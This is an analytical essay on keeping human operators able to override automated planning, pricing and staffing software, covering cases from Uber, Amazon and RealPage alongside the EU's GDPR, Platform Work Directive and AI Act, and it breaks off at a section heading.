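A fixed rule works well for a snowstorm. Forecasters see it coming, the authorities declare an emergency, and the cap takes effect at a known hour. Drivers know in advance the most they can earn, and riders in every district get the same limit.

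It works less well for unexpected events. On 12 April 2022, after a shooting on the New York subway, people trying to leave the area saw high Uber fares. Uber then disabled surge pricing, capped fares across the city and offered refunds for unintended charges, according to Fortune (2022). Refunds could not help anyone who had seen the high fare and walked instead.

Uber now has four regional security centres that work around the clock and may cap fares in an area as soon as they judge that a major emergency may have occurred, without waiting for an official declaration. Staff must still recognise the emergency, and the company decides what counts as one. It might act sooner in a city full of journalists than in a small town, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had treated similar events differently. Staff can also come under pressure to refuse a cap on a profitable night.

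A company can use judgement to start a restraint and a rule to limit it. For example, a duty manager could immediately cap fares at the normal rate for up to six hours. After that, the published formula would apply unless a more senior person extended the stricter cap and recorded why. This lets the company respond quickly to a shooting and prevents any single employee from leaving an emergency measure in place for weeks.

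### Trigger, scope, owner and end

The trigger for a limit should be something that people can recognise at the time. An abnormal disruption of the market may be clear to a court a year later, but a declared snow emergency or a price below cost is easier to act on immediately. Software can check a price against a cost in a fraction of a second, but it can't detect a shooting from fares alone, because a concert produces the same jump in demand.

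The scope determines how much harmless activity the restraint stops. If the grower's strawberries may be contaminated, pausing all fruit orders would empty shelves needlessly, while pausing orders at a single store would leave the other stores exposed. Scope also covers substitutes. A cap on UberX alone could lead drivers to switch to a more expensive service, and the 2014 agreement covered UberX, Uber Black and Uber SUV.

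A restraint also needs an owner with enough information to lift it. The food safety manager, who receives the laboratory results, can tell whether the grower's strawberries are safe again, but a store manager can't. Without a named owner, each person who notices the pause may assume someone else is dealing with it.

A limit with an end date also needs a rule for what happens if nobody acts. A price cap can lapse unless its owner renews it, because a forgotten cap eventually causes shortages. The food safety manager must review the strawberry pause on Tuesday at noon, but if she is ill or the results are late, the orders should stay paused. A week without one grower's strawberries costs the company some profit, whereas resuming too early could make customers ill.

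## Authority and blame: whether an operator is free to say no

The food safety manager has formal authority to keep the pause on the grower's strawberries in place until the laboratory results arrive. But if the sales director blames her for every empty shelf, she may lift it early, even though her authority hasn't changed.

An operator with formal authority to override a decision has effective authority only if she also has information about the decision, time to examine it, enough standing for colleagues to act on her change, and protection from penalty if a reasonable override turns out badly.

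An override button can be useless if the operator lacks the time to review decisions, the authority to change them, or the freedom to disagree without being penalized. A planner who reviews 5,000 default decisions in an eight-hour day has under six seconds for each, so she can rarely use her knowledge of the stores. A night dispatcher may have the time and the facts, but if the depot crew follows the software's plan until the day manager confirms a change, her override has no effect until morning. A store manager may accept an order she knows is wrong because head office ranks managers by how often they follow the software.

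### Trust, fatigue and fear

Some operators approve a bad decision because they believe it is a good one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

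An operator may spot a mistake in an automated decision and approve it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, suggest that a recommendation can change what a person wants as well as what she believes. She may fear an audit if she departs from the recommendation, or feel a loss more keenly when she could have avoided it by following the recommendation.

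A company can find out whether operators trust the software too much or feel unable to overrule it by asking for their own estimates before and after they see the software's. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 punnets and a planner expects 40. If she raises her estimate to 95 without learning anything to justify it, she trusts the software too much, and showing her the forecast's inputs may help. If she still expects 40 but approves an order for 100, better information won't change her behaviour. Her manager should ask what she thinks would happen to her if she cut the order.

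### The personal cost of going against the software

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the operator and the company want the same result, but the operator bears an extra cost if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Suppose a dispatcher has to choose between a bridge that may be closed by flooding and a detour. A needless detour costs the company $200, and sending the lorries to a closed bridge costs it $800. If p is the chance that the bridge is closed, the bridge is the cheaper choice on average when

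p × 800 < (1 − p) × 200

which means when p is below 20%.

Now suppose her manager investigates every mistake she makes against the software's advice, and she would pay $1,000 to avoid an investigation. Her threshold moves whichever route the software recommends. If it recommends the detour and she takes the bridge, a closed bridge costs her $1,800 instead of $800. If it recommends the bridge and she takes the detour, a needless detour costs her $1,200 instead of $200.

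| Situation | She takes the bridge if the chance of closure is below |
|---|---|
| No fear of blame | 20% |
| Software recommends the detour | 200 ÷ 2,000 = 10% |
| Software recommends the bridge | 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60% |

Suppose the software recommends the bridge and the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that it's closed. The bridge then costs the company $400 on average, and the detour $100. She still sends the lorries to the bridge, because the detour would cost her $600 on average once she counts the investigation. Her estimate already accounts for the recommendation, so the software's information can't explain her choice.

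The same fear can cancel the benefit of having advice. McLaughlin and Spiess use an example in which the person and the software each have half of the relevant information. In the dispatcher's case, the software might measure rain in the hills while the dispatcher hears from drivers about debris at the bridge. Each danger has a score from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the bridge closes when the two scores add up to at least 1. The software recommends the detour when its rain score is above one half, and the dispatcher sees the recommendation but not the score. With the costs above, the averages per decision are as follows.

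| Arrangement | Average cost to the company |
|---|---|
| No advice | $80 |
| Advice, no fear of blame | $40 |
| Advice, blame she would pay $1,000 to avoid | $61 |
| Advice, blame she would pay $3,000 to avoid | $88 |

The advice is the same in the last three rows. In the last row, the dispatcher follows it so closely that the company loses the benefit of most of what she knows about the debris, and the company would do better to switch the software off. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that in some situations every rule for giving recommendations does worse than giving none.

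They propose that the software give recommendations less often if people are especially reluctant to go against it, and give none when it is least certain. If the software in the example gives no recommendation whenever the rain score is in the middle third of the scale, the average cost with $1,000 of blame falls from $61 to $36. Part of the gain comes from information, because a dispatcher who knows why there is no recommendation learns that the rain is moderate. The rest comes from letting her choose without having to contradict a recommendation.

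Both changes work around the fear without reducing it. A manager could instead investigate costly mistakes whether or not the dispatcher had followed the software, and set consequences in proportion to the loss. Her threshold would then stay at 20%, because the cost to her of both kinds of mistake would rise by the same percentage. But if every mistake cost her the same extra $1,000, her threshold would be 40% whatever the software recommended.

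The model doesn't measure how strong the fear is in real depots. Its clearest empirical support comes from courts. McLaughlin and Spiess report that Albright (2023) isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that the recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

### Blame without control

Following the software protects the dispatcher in the bridge example, but it may not in other workplaces. Suppose a dispatcher has to approve 400 routes in an hour, which gives her nine seconds for each. Because the software's map has the wrong height for a railway bridge, one route sends a lorry under it that is too tall to fit. After the crash, the company correctly reports that the dispatcher approved the route.

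Researchers call a dispatcher in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She takes the blame for a system she barely controls, and this protects the people who chose the software, maintained the map and set her workload. The map may also stay wrong, because the company can record the cause as human error and replace her.

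The company could reply that somebody must answer for each route, and that people check more carefully when their names are on the decision. That is a good reason to hold the dispatcher responsible for errors she could have found in nine seconds, such as a delivery to the wrong city. She could not have checked the height of the bridge in that time, so whoever decided that nine seconds was enough should answer for that error.

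Blame can also make an operator too cautious. If she expects to be blamed whenever an approved route goes wrong, she may escalate far more routes than are worth reviewing. The routes then wait for her manager, who may have no more time to review them than she did.

### Amazon's managers and the off switch

Amazon has been testing software that decides where warehouse employees should work. Business Insider reported in July 2026, citing internal documents and messages, that managers kept working around it. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, one system calculates how many people are needed, another recommends moving them between areas, and a third automatically records when support staff sign in. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) adds that the system for moving people rechecks staffing every few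 minutes. The projected savings in the internal documents were nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year.

Managers ignored recommendations and asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, which limited managers' freedom to depart from the software's plan, one manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes. The manager who made the request had lost some formal authority but still had enough standing to get it back.

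The managers' complaints suggest they had sound local knowledge. They said the software removed people after a brief dip in the number of packages and pulled them away from urgent work. In El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, one supervisor blames the software's decisions for packages that travelled round the warehouse several times before anyone processed them properly. If two employees each need five minutes to move and settle in, moving them for a ten-minute dip and then back again wastes 20 minutes of work.

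But some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own areas to maintain productivity, according to IT之家. The internal documents describe overstaffing at some warehouses and managers who edited time records to hide hours. A manager who keeps 12 people when 10 would do is less likely to fall behind, but the area that needed the other two is left short-staffed. Hiding hours fits this motive well, though a manager with a good reason for extra staff might also do it if the software gave her no way to keep them openly.

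Even accurate local knowledge can be a poor basis for a decision. One manager asked whether the software took into account that Henry, a tall, heavy man, was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who was 67 and under five feet tall. The manager may have been right about these two people, but assigning work by age and size in general could treat many employees unfairly, so there may be good reason for software to ignore those facts.

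The direction of the overrides would suggest which explanation is right. Managers who were only guarding headcount would reject suggestions to remove people and accept suggestions to add them. Managers with better information would sometimes turn down extra people too. The test isn't conclusive, because a manager might have good information that mostly supports adding staff. It matters more whether the whole warehouse processes packages faster or more cheaply after an override, but the published accounts contain no such figures.

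Amazon's documents give a different reason for enforcement, which is that the company can't meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without it. This is partly right, because when a manager rejects a staffing plan, nobody sees how the plan would have worked. But if Amazon enforces every plan, nobody sees what the managers would have achieved on their own. Amazon could enforce the plan on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results, much as Zalando did with discounts.

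One of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual staffing changes by managers. That number falls whether managers stop hoarding staff or stop correcting bad plans. According to a planning document quoted by Shopifreaks, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

Amazon rejected the report's premise. It said it was testing the tools at a few American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It added that the message channel included only a few managers and was for collecting constructive criticism of the pilot. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* nevertheless reports that Amazon plans stricter controls to reduce manual overrides. If those controls limit how far a manager can depart from the plan, she will make the final decision only within those limits. She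 should then answer for how she uses the staff she has, and whoever set the limits should answer for a shortage she tried to prevent.

### Rents that were easy to accept

A software vendor can also pressure a customer's staff. The US government sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reports that prosecutors said the software let landlords compete less and raise prices. Part of the amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), concerns how RealPage allegedly got landlords to accept its recommendations.

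The government alleged that two of RealPage's products made recommendations easy to accept but harder and more time-consuming to decline. It also alleged that RealPage pushed clients to turn on "auto-accept", and that its pricing advisors acted as a "check and balance" on property managers to increase acceptance. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the complaint claimed that these advisors impeded landlords' employees who tried to reject a price. Landlords that wanted to use their own advisors allegedly had to send them on a several-day certification course.

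Small obstacles to declining a recommendation can have a large effect when there are many to review. Suppose a property manager has 200 recommended rents to review and thinks 40 are too high. If she can accept them all with a few clicks but needs 15 minutes to decline each one, declining all 40 takes ten hours. She may decline the worst five and accept the other 35. Nobody has forbidden her to decline those, and her employer may never learn that she disagreed with them.

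Private lawsuits made a stronger claim. PYMNTS reports an allegation that landlords had to use the software's price at least 80% of the time and justify any departure. Under such a rule, the property manager could decline all 40 of the rents she thinks are too high, but she would have to accept a 41st even if she thought it was too high as well. The quota would limit her overrides regardless of how many recommendations were wrong.

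Auto-accept makes a recommendation the default decision. The Justice Department (2025) defines it as a feature that automatically accepts a recommended price if it meets set conditions, such as a maximum rise or fall in rent. These conditions determine which recommendations a person reviews. If a landlord's settings accept rises of up to 5% but cuts of only up to 1%, a 4% rise takes effect without review, while a 4% cut must wait for approval. A tenant is then more likely to get the rise than the cut, even if the property manager would have approved both.

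Tenants had the most to gain from these overrides, but they were not part of the transaction between RealPage and the landlord. A landlord who accepts a rent that is $50 a month too high may make more money, especially if competitors do the same. The tenant pays the extra $50 and has no say in whether the property manager gets 15 minutes to decline the rent.

RealPage and the government announced a settlement in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage said the agreement provided "resolution and clarity" for its customers (Real Estate News, 2025). The company pointed out that the proposed terms included no financial penalties, damages or admission of wrongdoing, so the allegations about pressure remain unproven.

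Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that, under the proposed terms, RealPage may train its software only on lease data at least 12 months old, and its models may not analyse areas smaller than a state. The Justice Department adds that the company must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. According to Reed Smith, the terms would last seven years, or four if the department decided it no longer needed to oversee the company.

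Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains that the terms also require landlords to remain in control of pricing, so they must be able to configure auto-accept. This helps a landlord who wants its staff to review prices, but it does less for a property manager whose employer turns auto-accept on, or turns it off without giving her time to read the recommended prices. Removing a feature that limits price decreases may help tenants more, because it works even when the manager is too busy to review prices.

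### Does supervising software make people worse at it?

An operator with time, standing and protection may still lack the skill to judge a plan. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system can do more by itself, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction.

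Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct once it passes its tests. Some become so unfamiliar with the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems. Initial research also found less brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. Beginners may be worse off than experts because they may never acquire the skill.

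*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that gathers evidence for one view, and most of that evidence doesn't concern planners. Writing an essay with a language model, for example, is different from checking someone else's order. The studies make it plausible that a planner's judgement will deteriorate, but they don't show how quickly or how much.

Operators should also still be able to contribute some information after automation. A store manager who has not calculated an order for two years will still see the posters for the school fair, though she may no longer be able to judge whether the store will sell 10 extra punnets or 60 because of it. Her loss of skill is therefore a stronger argument against letting her set the order than against letting her report the fair to someone who still makes such estimates.

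Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add points of friction that make people stop and think before approving something, and design screens that help them track what the system is doing. Employers should train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks to protect their attention, and preserve their skills in the work itself.

The effect of friction depends on where it is placed. A screen that asks a planner for her own estimate before she approves an unusually large order makes careless acceptance harder, whereas the alleged obstacles at RealPage made refusal harder. Even well-placed friction can do harm if it appears too often, because planners will learn to dismiss it along with other prompts. Rotating planners to another region every three months will keep them more alert, but they will lack local knowledge, such as which town has a market on Thursdays.

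Regular practice is a less demanding way to preserve skill. Each week the system could give a planner ten randomly chosen orders and have her estimate demand before it shows its own figures. At three minutes each, this would take half an hour. It would keep her from anchoring on the system's figures for those orders, and after a few months the company would have a record of how her estimates compare with the system's. If she gets steadily worse, the company needs to train her or stop relying on her to catch errors.

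### What a log of reasons can show

Many of these problems are easier to find if operators record why they changed a decision. A reason the manager writes on Thursday, before Saturday's sales are known, is better evidence of what she knew than an explanation she gives on Monday. Repeated reasons, such as having nobody free to unpack on Fridays, point to costs that the software leaves out. A log can also protect an operator. If the dispatcher recorded that she wanted to close a route and her manager refused, an investigator will find it harder to blame her for the crash.

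But a logged reason can be false or irrelevant. Managers who choose "local knowledge" from a menu may know about a road closure or may simply want more staff. Even a plausible reason does not show that the override worked. The log also omits changes made outside the system, such as Amazon's hidden hours.

Overrides that operators wanted to make but didn't are hard to find in a log. Suppose two depots each handle 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. At one, the dispatchers notice 20 errors and correct them all. At the other, they notice 45 but correct only 20 because they fear being punished. Both logs contain 20 overrides with good reasons, even though the first depot needs better ways to spot errors and the second needs a manager who doesn't punish people for correcting them.

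The log may discourage overrides. If an operator has to explain herself only when she overrides the software, accepting its decision is always less work and leaves less for an auditor to criticise. A company can reduce this imbalance by also asking operators to explain a random sample of acceptances. The form should also include the answer "I disagreed but followed the recommendation". At the second depot, that answer could reveal the 25 missing corrections, if the dispatchers trust their manager not to use it against them.

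A company that doubts its operators' answers can test them by mixing 20 deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones, blocking the wrong ones from taking effect, and counting how many the operators reject. Someone other than their manager can then ask the operators why they approved the rest. Some will not have noticed the error. Others may have noticed it but thought it safer to agree, or tried to reject the recommendation and given up because it took too many screens.

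## Legal duties to keep a person able to intervene

European Union law requires companies to keep a person able to change some automated decisions, mostly decisions about workers. In one case it also protects that person from being disciplined for doing so, and a food delivery platform in Italy that disciplines an operator for overruling its software may now be breaking the law. Some of these rules don't apply yet. The table shows the position in December 2026.

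| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person made solely by software | In force throughout the EU |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Decisions about people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo | Due in national law by 2 December 2026; four states met the deadline |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |

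### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side of the story and contest the decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes researcher Cornelia Kutterer, who suggests that companies planning human oversight of AI take cues from the GDPR.

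Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its scope depends heavily on how that word is read. If any human involvement were enough to avoid Article 22, a company could defeat the right by paying someone to click "approve" on every decision.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of draft examples for the AI Act, describes a ride-hailing platform whose software adjusts each driver's pay in real time, using passenger ratings, acceptance rates and completion times. Drivers can appeal, but appeals rarely change anything, and the Commission concludes that the algorithm alone determines pay in practice. Whether an algorithm alone makes the decision is also a question under Article 22 of the GDPR.

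Rare reversals don't prove that a review is a formality, however. If 1,000 drivers appeal and 10 win, the reviewers may be approving whatever the software decided, or the software may have been right about the other 990. A better test is to give reviewers a sample of the files without the software's decision. If they disagree with the software in 20% of those cases but reverse only 1% when they can see its decision, the review is mostly a formality.

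### Rights for people who work through apps

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, sets much more detailed requirements for the people who review automated decisions. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee these decisions effectively. The staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, including whether they treat workers equally.

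A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and any other decision that does comparable harm. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) calls this a ban on firing by algorithm.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of automated decisions and a contact person with whom to discuss them. If a worker isn't satisfied, she can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it no longer can, compensate her.

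A suspended courier who is paid by the delivery and earns €80 a day, five days a week, could lose €800 if she waits two weeks for an answer. The rule that a person must make the initial decision to suspend her may therefore protect her more than the right to a review, if that person has time to read her file.

These rights come from a directive, which tells governments what their laws must achieve, so a courier generally can't enforce them against a private company until her country has put them into national law. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), relaying a report by the news site EUobserver, lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the only states to meet the deadline. According to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia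 had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans.

Human Rights Watch counted eight states that by late November had not published a draft law to transpose the EU Platform Work Directive. One was Germany. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) records that the country's upper house had asked the government for a bill on 25 September. Poland published a draft in August that goes further than the directive requires.

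The Commission can take governments that miss the directive's deadline to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a law to protect whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, because employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

Estonia chose a minimal version of the directive. The Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt welcomed the July bill because its drivers would remain independent contractors, according to Delovye Vedomosti's *Платформы довольны* (2026). The delivery company Wolt said that going beyond the directive's text would have been an unjustified administrative burden. The bill still gave these contractors protection against automated dismissal, so a driver doesn't have to win employee status first.

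An Estonian official told the newspaper that a person must "take part" in decisions to dismiss a worker, block an account or limit payments. The directive is stricter for dismissals and blocked accounts, because it requires a person to make the decision. Someone who forwards the software's list of suspensions has arguably taken part but hasn't decided anything. If the final law uses the official's phrase, Estonian courts may have to settle how much the person must do.

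### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used to manage workers. Companies therefore don't have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet, but a company that buys rostering software now will probably still be using it when they apply.

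Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which is mainly the responsibility of the provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee the system are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
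- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The Act places these duties to escalate and suspend use on the organisation, while the individual overseer has the power to override.

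Neither article requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. The Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A retailer can let its software publish rosters that take effect by default, as long as a competent person can change them.

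This oversight also has a narrower purpose than an operator's usual job. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A manager who moves a good salesperson to Saturday because she expects more customers uses the same override control, but for a purpose the Act doesn't address.

The AI Act covers most of what an operator needs for effective authority, but it is less explicit than the Platform Work Directive about time for review and protection from penalties. An employer that gives a trained employee less than a minute to check each roster has still given her authority, and could claim to have given her support. A court might decide that the "necessary support" required by Article 26 includes enough time, but the article doesn't specify this. It also doesn't forbid the employer to penalise her for a reasonable override.

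The requirement to keep overseers aware of over-reliance may also do little by itself, since an explicit warning in the European hiring experiments did not stop people from following discriminatory advice. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs may show what the software decided, but the article doesn't require operators to record why they agreed or disagreed with it.

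### Which planning systems are high-risk

Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, worker management and critical infrastructure are the most relevant to planning. Worker management includes software that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics, monitors and evaluates their performance, or makes decisions affecting the terms of their work.

One of the Commission's examples is a retail or logistics company whose software assigns shifts, rest periods and on-call hours. The software ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, refused offers and ratings, and gives the most important shifts to the highest-ranked. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer and less predictable shifts. The Commission classes this system as high-risk because it evaluates people and affects their pay.

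Software that tells couriers where demand is likely to be high falls outside the category, as long as couriers can ignore the suggestion without penalty, nobody records who followed it, and ignoring it doesn't reduce their access to later work. A system that tracks parcels and reports deviations from the planned route is also outside, because it checks the delivery rather than the employee.

A company can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by adding a human reviewer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The guidelines also treat connected programs as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. A retailer that buys one program to score its staff and another to turn the scores into a roster would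 still have a high-risk system.

For infrastructure, the duties depend on whether the software is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* counts software that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic as a safety component, but not software that only analyses traffic flow. It also excludes forecasts of electricity demand and short-term forecasts of grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could mislead market players and affect the grid's stability, but excludes these forecasts because the link between the forecast and the harm is indirect.

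This boundary is hard to apply. The same page includes software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but excludes software that detects such anomalies for an operator to check. An electricity company could plausibly describe the same product either way. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

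Most software that orders stock or sets shop prices falls into neither category. If it orders ten times too many strawberries, the shop loses money, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to be able to stop the order.

### Three systems under these rules

A dispatch app that offers the best orders to the couriers with the highest ratings is likely to fall under all three laws. Suppose floods have closed a bridge, and a courier refuses three orders that would take her across it. The app counts refusals, so it sends her fewer orders and later suspends her account. In Italy, a person now has to decide whether to suspend her. The software can still cut her orders by itself, unless the cut harms her as much as a suspension would. If it does cut them, she can ask for an explanation and a review. In Germany, she has to rely on Article 22 and other existing law until the government acts.

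Not every company with drivers is a platform. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four conditions:

- The company provides its service at least partly at a distance by electronic means.
- It does so at the request of whoever receives the service.
- Organising individuals' paid work is a necessary and essential part of the service.
- The company uses automated monitoring or decision-making.

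An app that delivers restaurant meals meets all four conditions. A supermarket that restocks its own stores by lorry probably doesn't, because no outside customer requests the trips. A parcel company with a booking app is harder to classify, and Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) calls it a common misconception that the directive applies only to "gig-economy" businesses.

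Whether a shop's rostering software is high-risk depends on what it uses to choose people. If it ranks employees by punctuality and ratings, it closely matches the Commission's example, and the retailer will have to tell employees and their representatives before using it. If it uses only availability, contracted hours and forecast demand, it is probably not high-risk, though a lawyer could argue that a roster that cuts an employee's hours affects her terms of work.

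A roster that gives late shifts to the newest employees falls between these two cases. The Commission lists length of service among the inputs of a high-risk system that assigns teachers and doctors to posts, but those postings last for years, while a roster assigns individual shifts. Until the courts decide, a cautious retailer would treat its roster as high-risk if it uses any information about an employee other than availability, skills and contract.

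Grocery pricing software that raises the price of strawberries from £3 to £3.40 for every customer isn't high-risk, doesn't manage platform workers and makes no decision about a particular person, so none of the three laws requires a manager to be able to change the price. Article 22 could apply to personalised prices if they affected a customer significantly enough, but a 40p difference on a punnet of strawberries is unlikely to do so.

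### Harms that these duties miss

The right to contest a decision belongs to the person it concerns, so it does little about small losses spread over many people. If pricing software adds 3p to each of five million punnets, customers pay £150,000 more in total, but no single customer loses enough to claim a significant effect.

Other people can be seriously harmed by a decision that isn't legally about them. Residents of the village whose only shop gets none of the 300 trays can't demand an explanation from the regional planner, and neither can parents at a school on a new lorry route. The company routing tool that sends lorries past the school probably isn't high-risk, although the software controlling the traffic lights outside may be. The grower's neighbours, who have less water because a plan increased demand for strawberries, have an even weaker claim to a review.

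Individual rights can also fail to reveal discrimination. An employee in group B who asks why she works late will be told that the software gives late shifts to recent recruits, which is true and sounds reasonable. She won't be told that group B has 300 of the chain's 400 late shifts. The directive's two-yearly evaluation could reveal such a pattern on a delivery platform. In a shop, monitoring under the AI Act might reveal it if the system is high-risk and the provider's instructions require the retailer to check for it. Discrimination law applies in either case, but she can't use it until somebody notices the pattern.

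For many of these harms, the law can instead limit the decision itself. The proposed RealPage settlement would restrict the data and features of rent-setting software, whether or not a property manager objects to a rent. EU working-time law generally entitles employees to 11 consecutive hours of rest a day, so a roster that leaves only seven hours between shifts is usually unlawful even if a manager approved it. A council can ban heavy lorries from the street outside a school, whether a dispatcher or a program planned the route.

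## Decision frameworks compared on one case

The law leaves most planning decisions to the company. For the hard ones, a company can adopt a decision framework, which settles in advance who may intervene and on what grounds. Researchers and consultants have proposed several, and their differences are easiest to see on a single invented case.

A hurricane will reach a coastal city in two days. At two o'clock, a retailer's planning system proposes to raise the price of a case of water from $5 to $9 and to send 500 of its 10,000 cases to the city's poorest district. Both changes take effect at three unless the duty planner stops them. No emergency price law applies yet.

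The retailer pays $4 a case and expects to sell all the water at either price, so the price increase would raise its profit from $10,000 to $50,000. The city estimates that residents need 12,500 cases, including 2,500 in the poorest district. The system's plan would meet 20% of the need there and 95% elsewhere. The system sends the district so little because it allocates water by forecast sales, and few people there can pay $9. Sending 2,000 cases to the district and 8,000 elsewhere would meet 80% of the need in both places.

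### Should a person decide this at all?

Gartner's advice applies long before the storm. According to MHL News, Gartner recommends that companies classify each important decision as strategic, tactical or operational and define the business outcome they want. They would then choose whether AI should support, augment or automate the decision, based on its value, complexity, risk and need for human judgement.

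Sharing out 10,000 cases of water is a fairly simple operational decision, which favours automation. But a mistake could leave people without water, and MHL News reports that Gartner advises using AI to support human judgement when the stakes are higher. IT-Online's *Supply chain planning threatened by AI hype and ‘agent washing’* (2026) reports that Gartner considers ethical judgement and dynamic cost trade-offs poorly suited to AI agents before 2027. The water plan involves both, so a person should decide.

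A company can easily get this wrong by sorting decisions only by type. Sending water to shops is routine replenishment in any other week, so if the company classed it as automatic in January, the hurricane plan could take effect without anyone reading it. To prevent this, the company could require a person to approve every decision about water, food and fuel once forecasters issue a hurricane watch.

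Gartner's classification assigns the decision to the planner but offers little help in making it. The system's plan is good if the company defined its desired outcome as profit, but bad if it wanted to supply every district. Gartner also advises companies to track whether planners reduce manual workarounds, and a careless manager could count an override during a hurricane as a workaround.

*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a vision statement by 42 researchers and practitioners in operations management. They expect managers to decide which objectives matter, check whether a model's assumptions fit the situation, and make exceptions when conditions change. The model here assumes that past purchases show what people need. That is a poor assumption before a hurricane, so the planner has grounds for an exception.

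It is less clear what the exception should be. On pricing, Cohen and colleagues explain that higher prices during scarcity reduce demand and protect service levels. On disaster relief, they want distribution to take account of fairness, and give "most vulnerable first" as an example. The water is both retail stock and a relief supply, so the first passage supports the $9 price and the second supports sending more water to the district. A service level can also be misleading in an emergency, because if it counts only customers willing to pay $9, it will be high even while people who can't pay go without.

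Lokad (2025), which sells planning software, questioned whether an earlier version of the statement would help a practitioner make better decisions on Monday morning. The criticism is fair for a planner who has an hour to decide, although the statement is mainly an agenda for research and practice. Cohen and colleagues do offer one useful hint, citing studies by Kwon and others in which managers' changes to computer-generated rosters were associated with higher labour productivity. The managers could tell firm constraints from flexible ones. Similarly, the planner could phone the district's store to ask whether it can take 2,000 cases, even if the system records room for only 500.

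### How much harm is too much?

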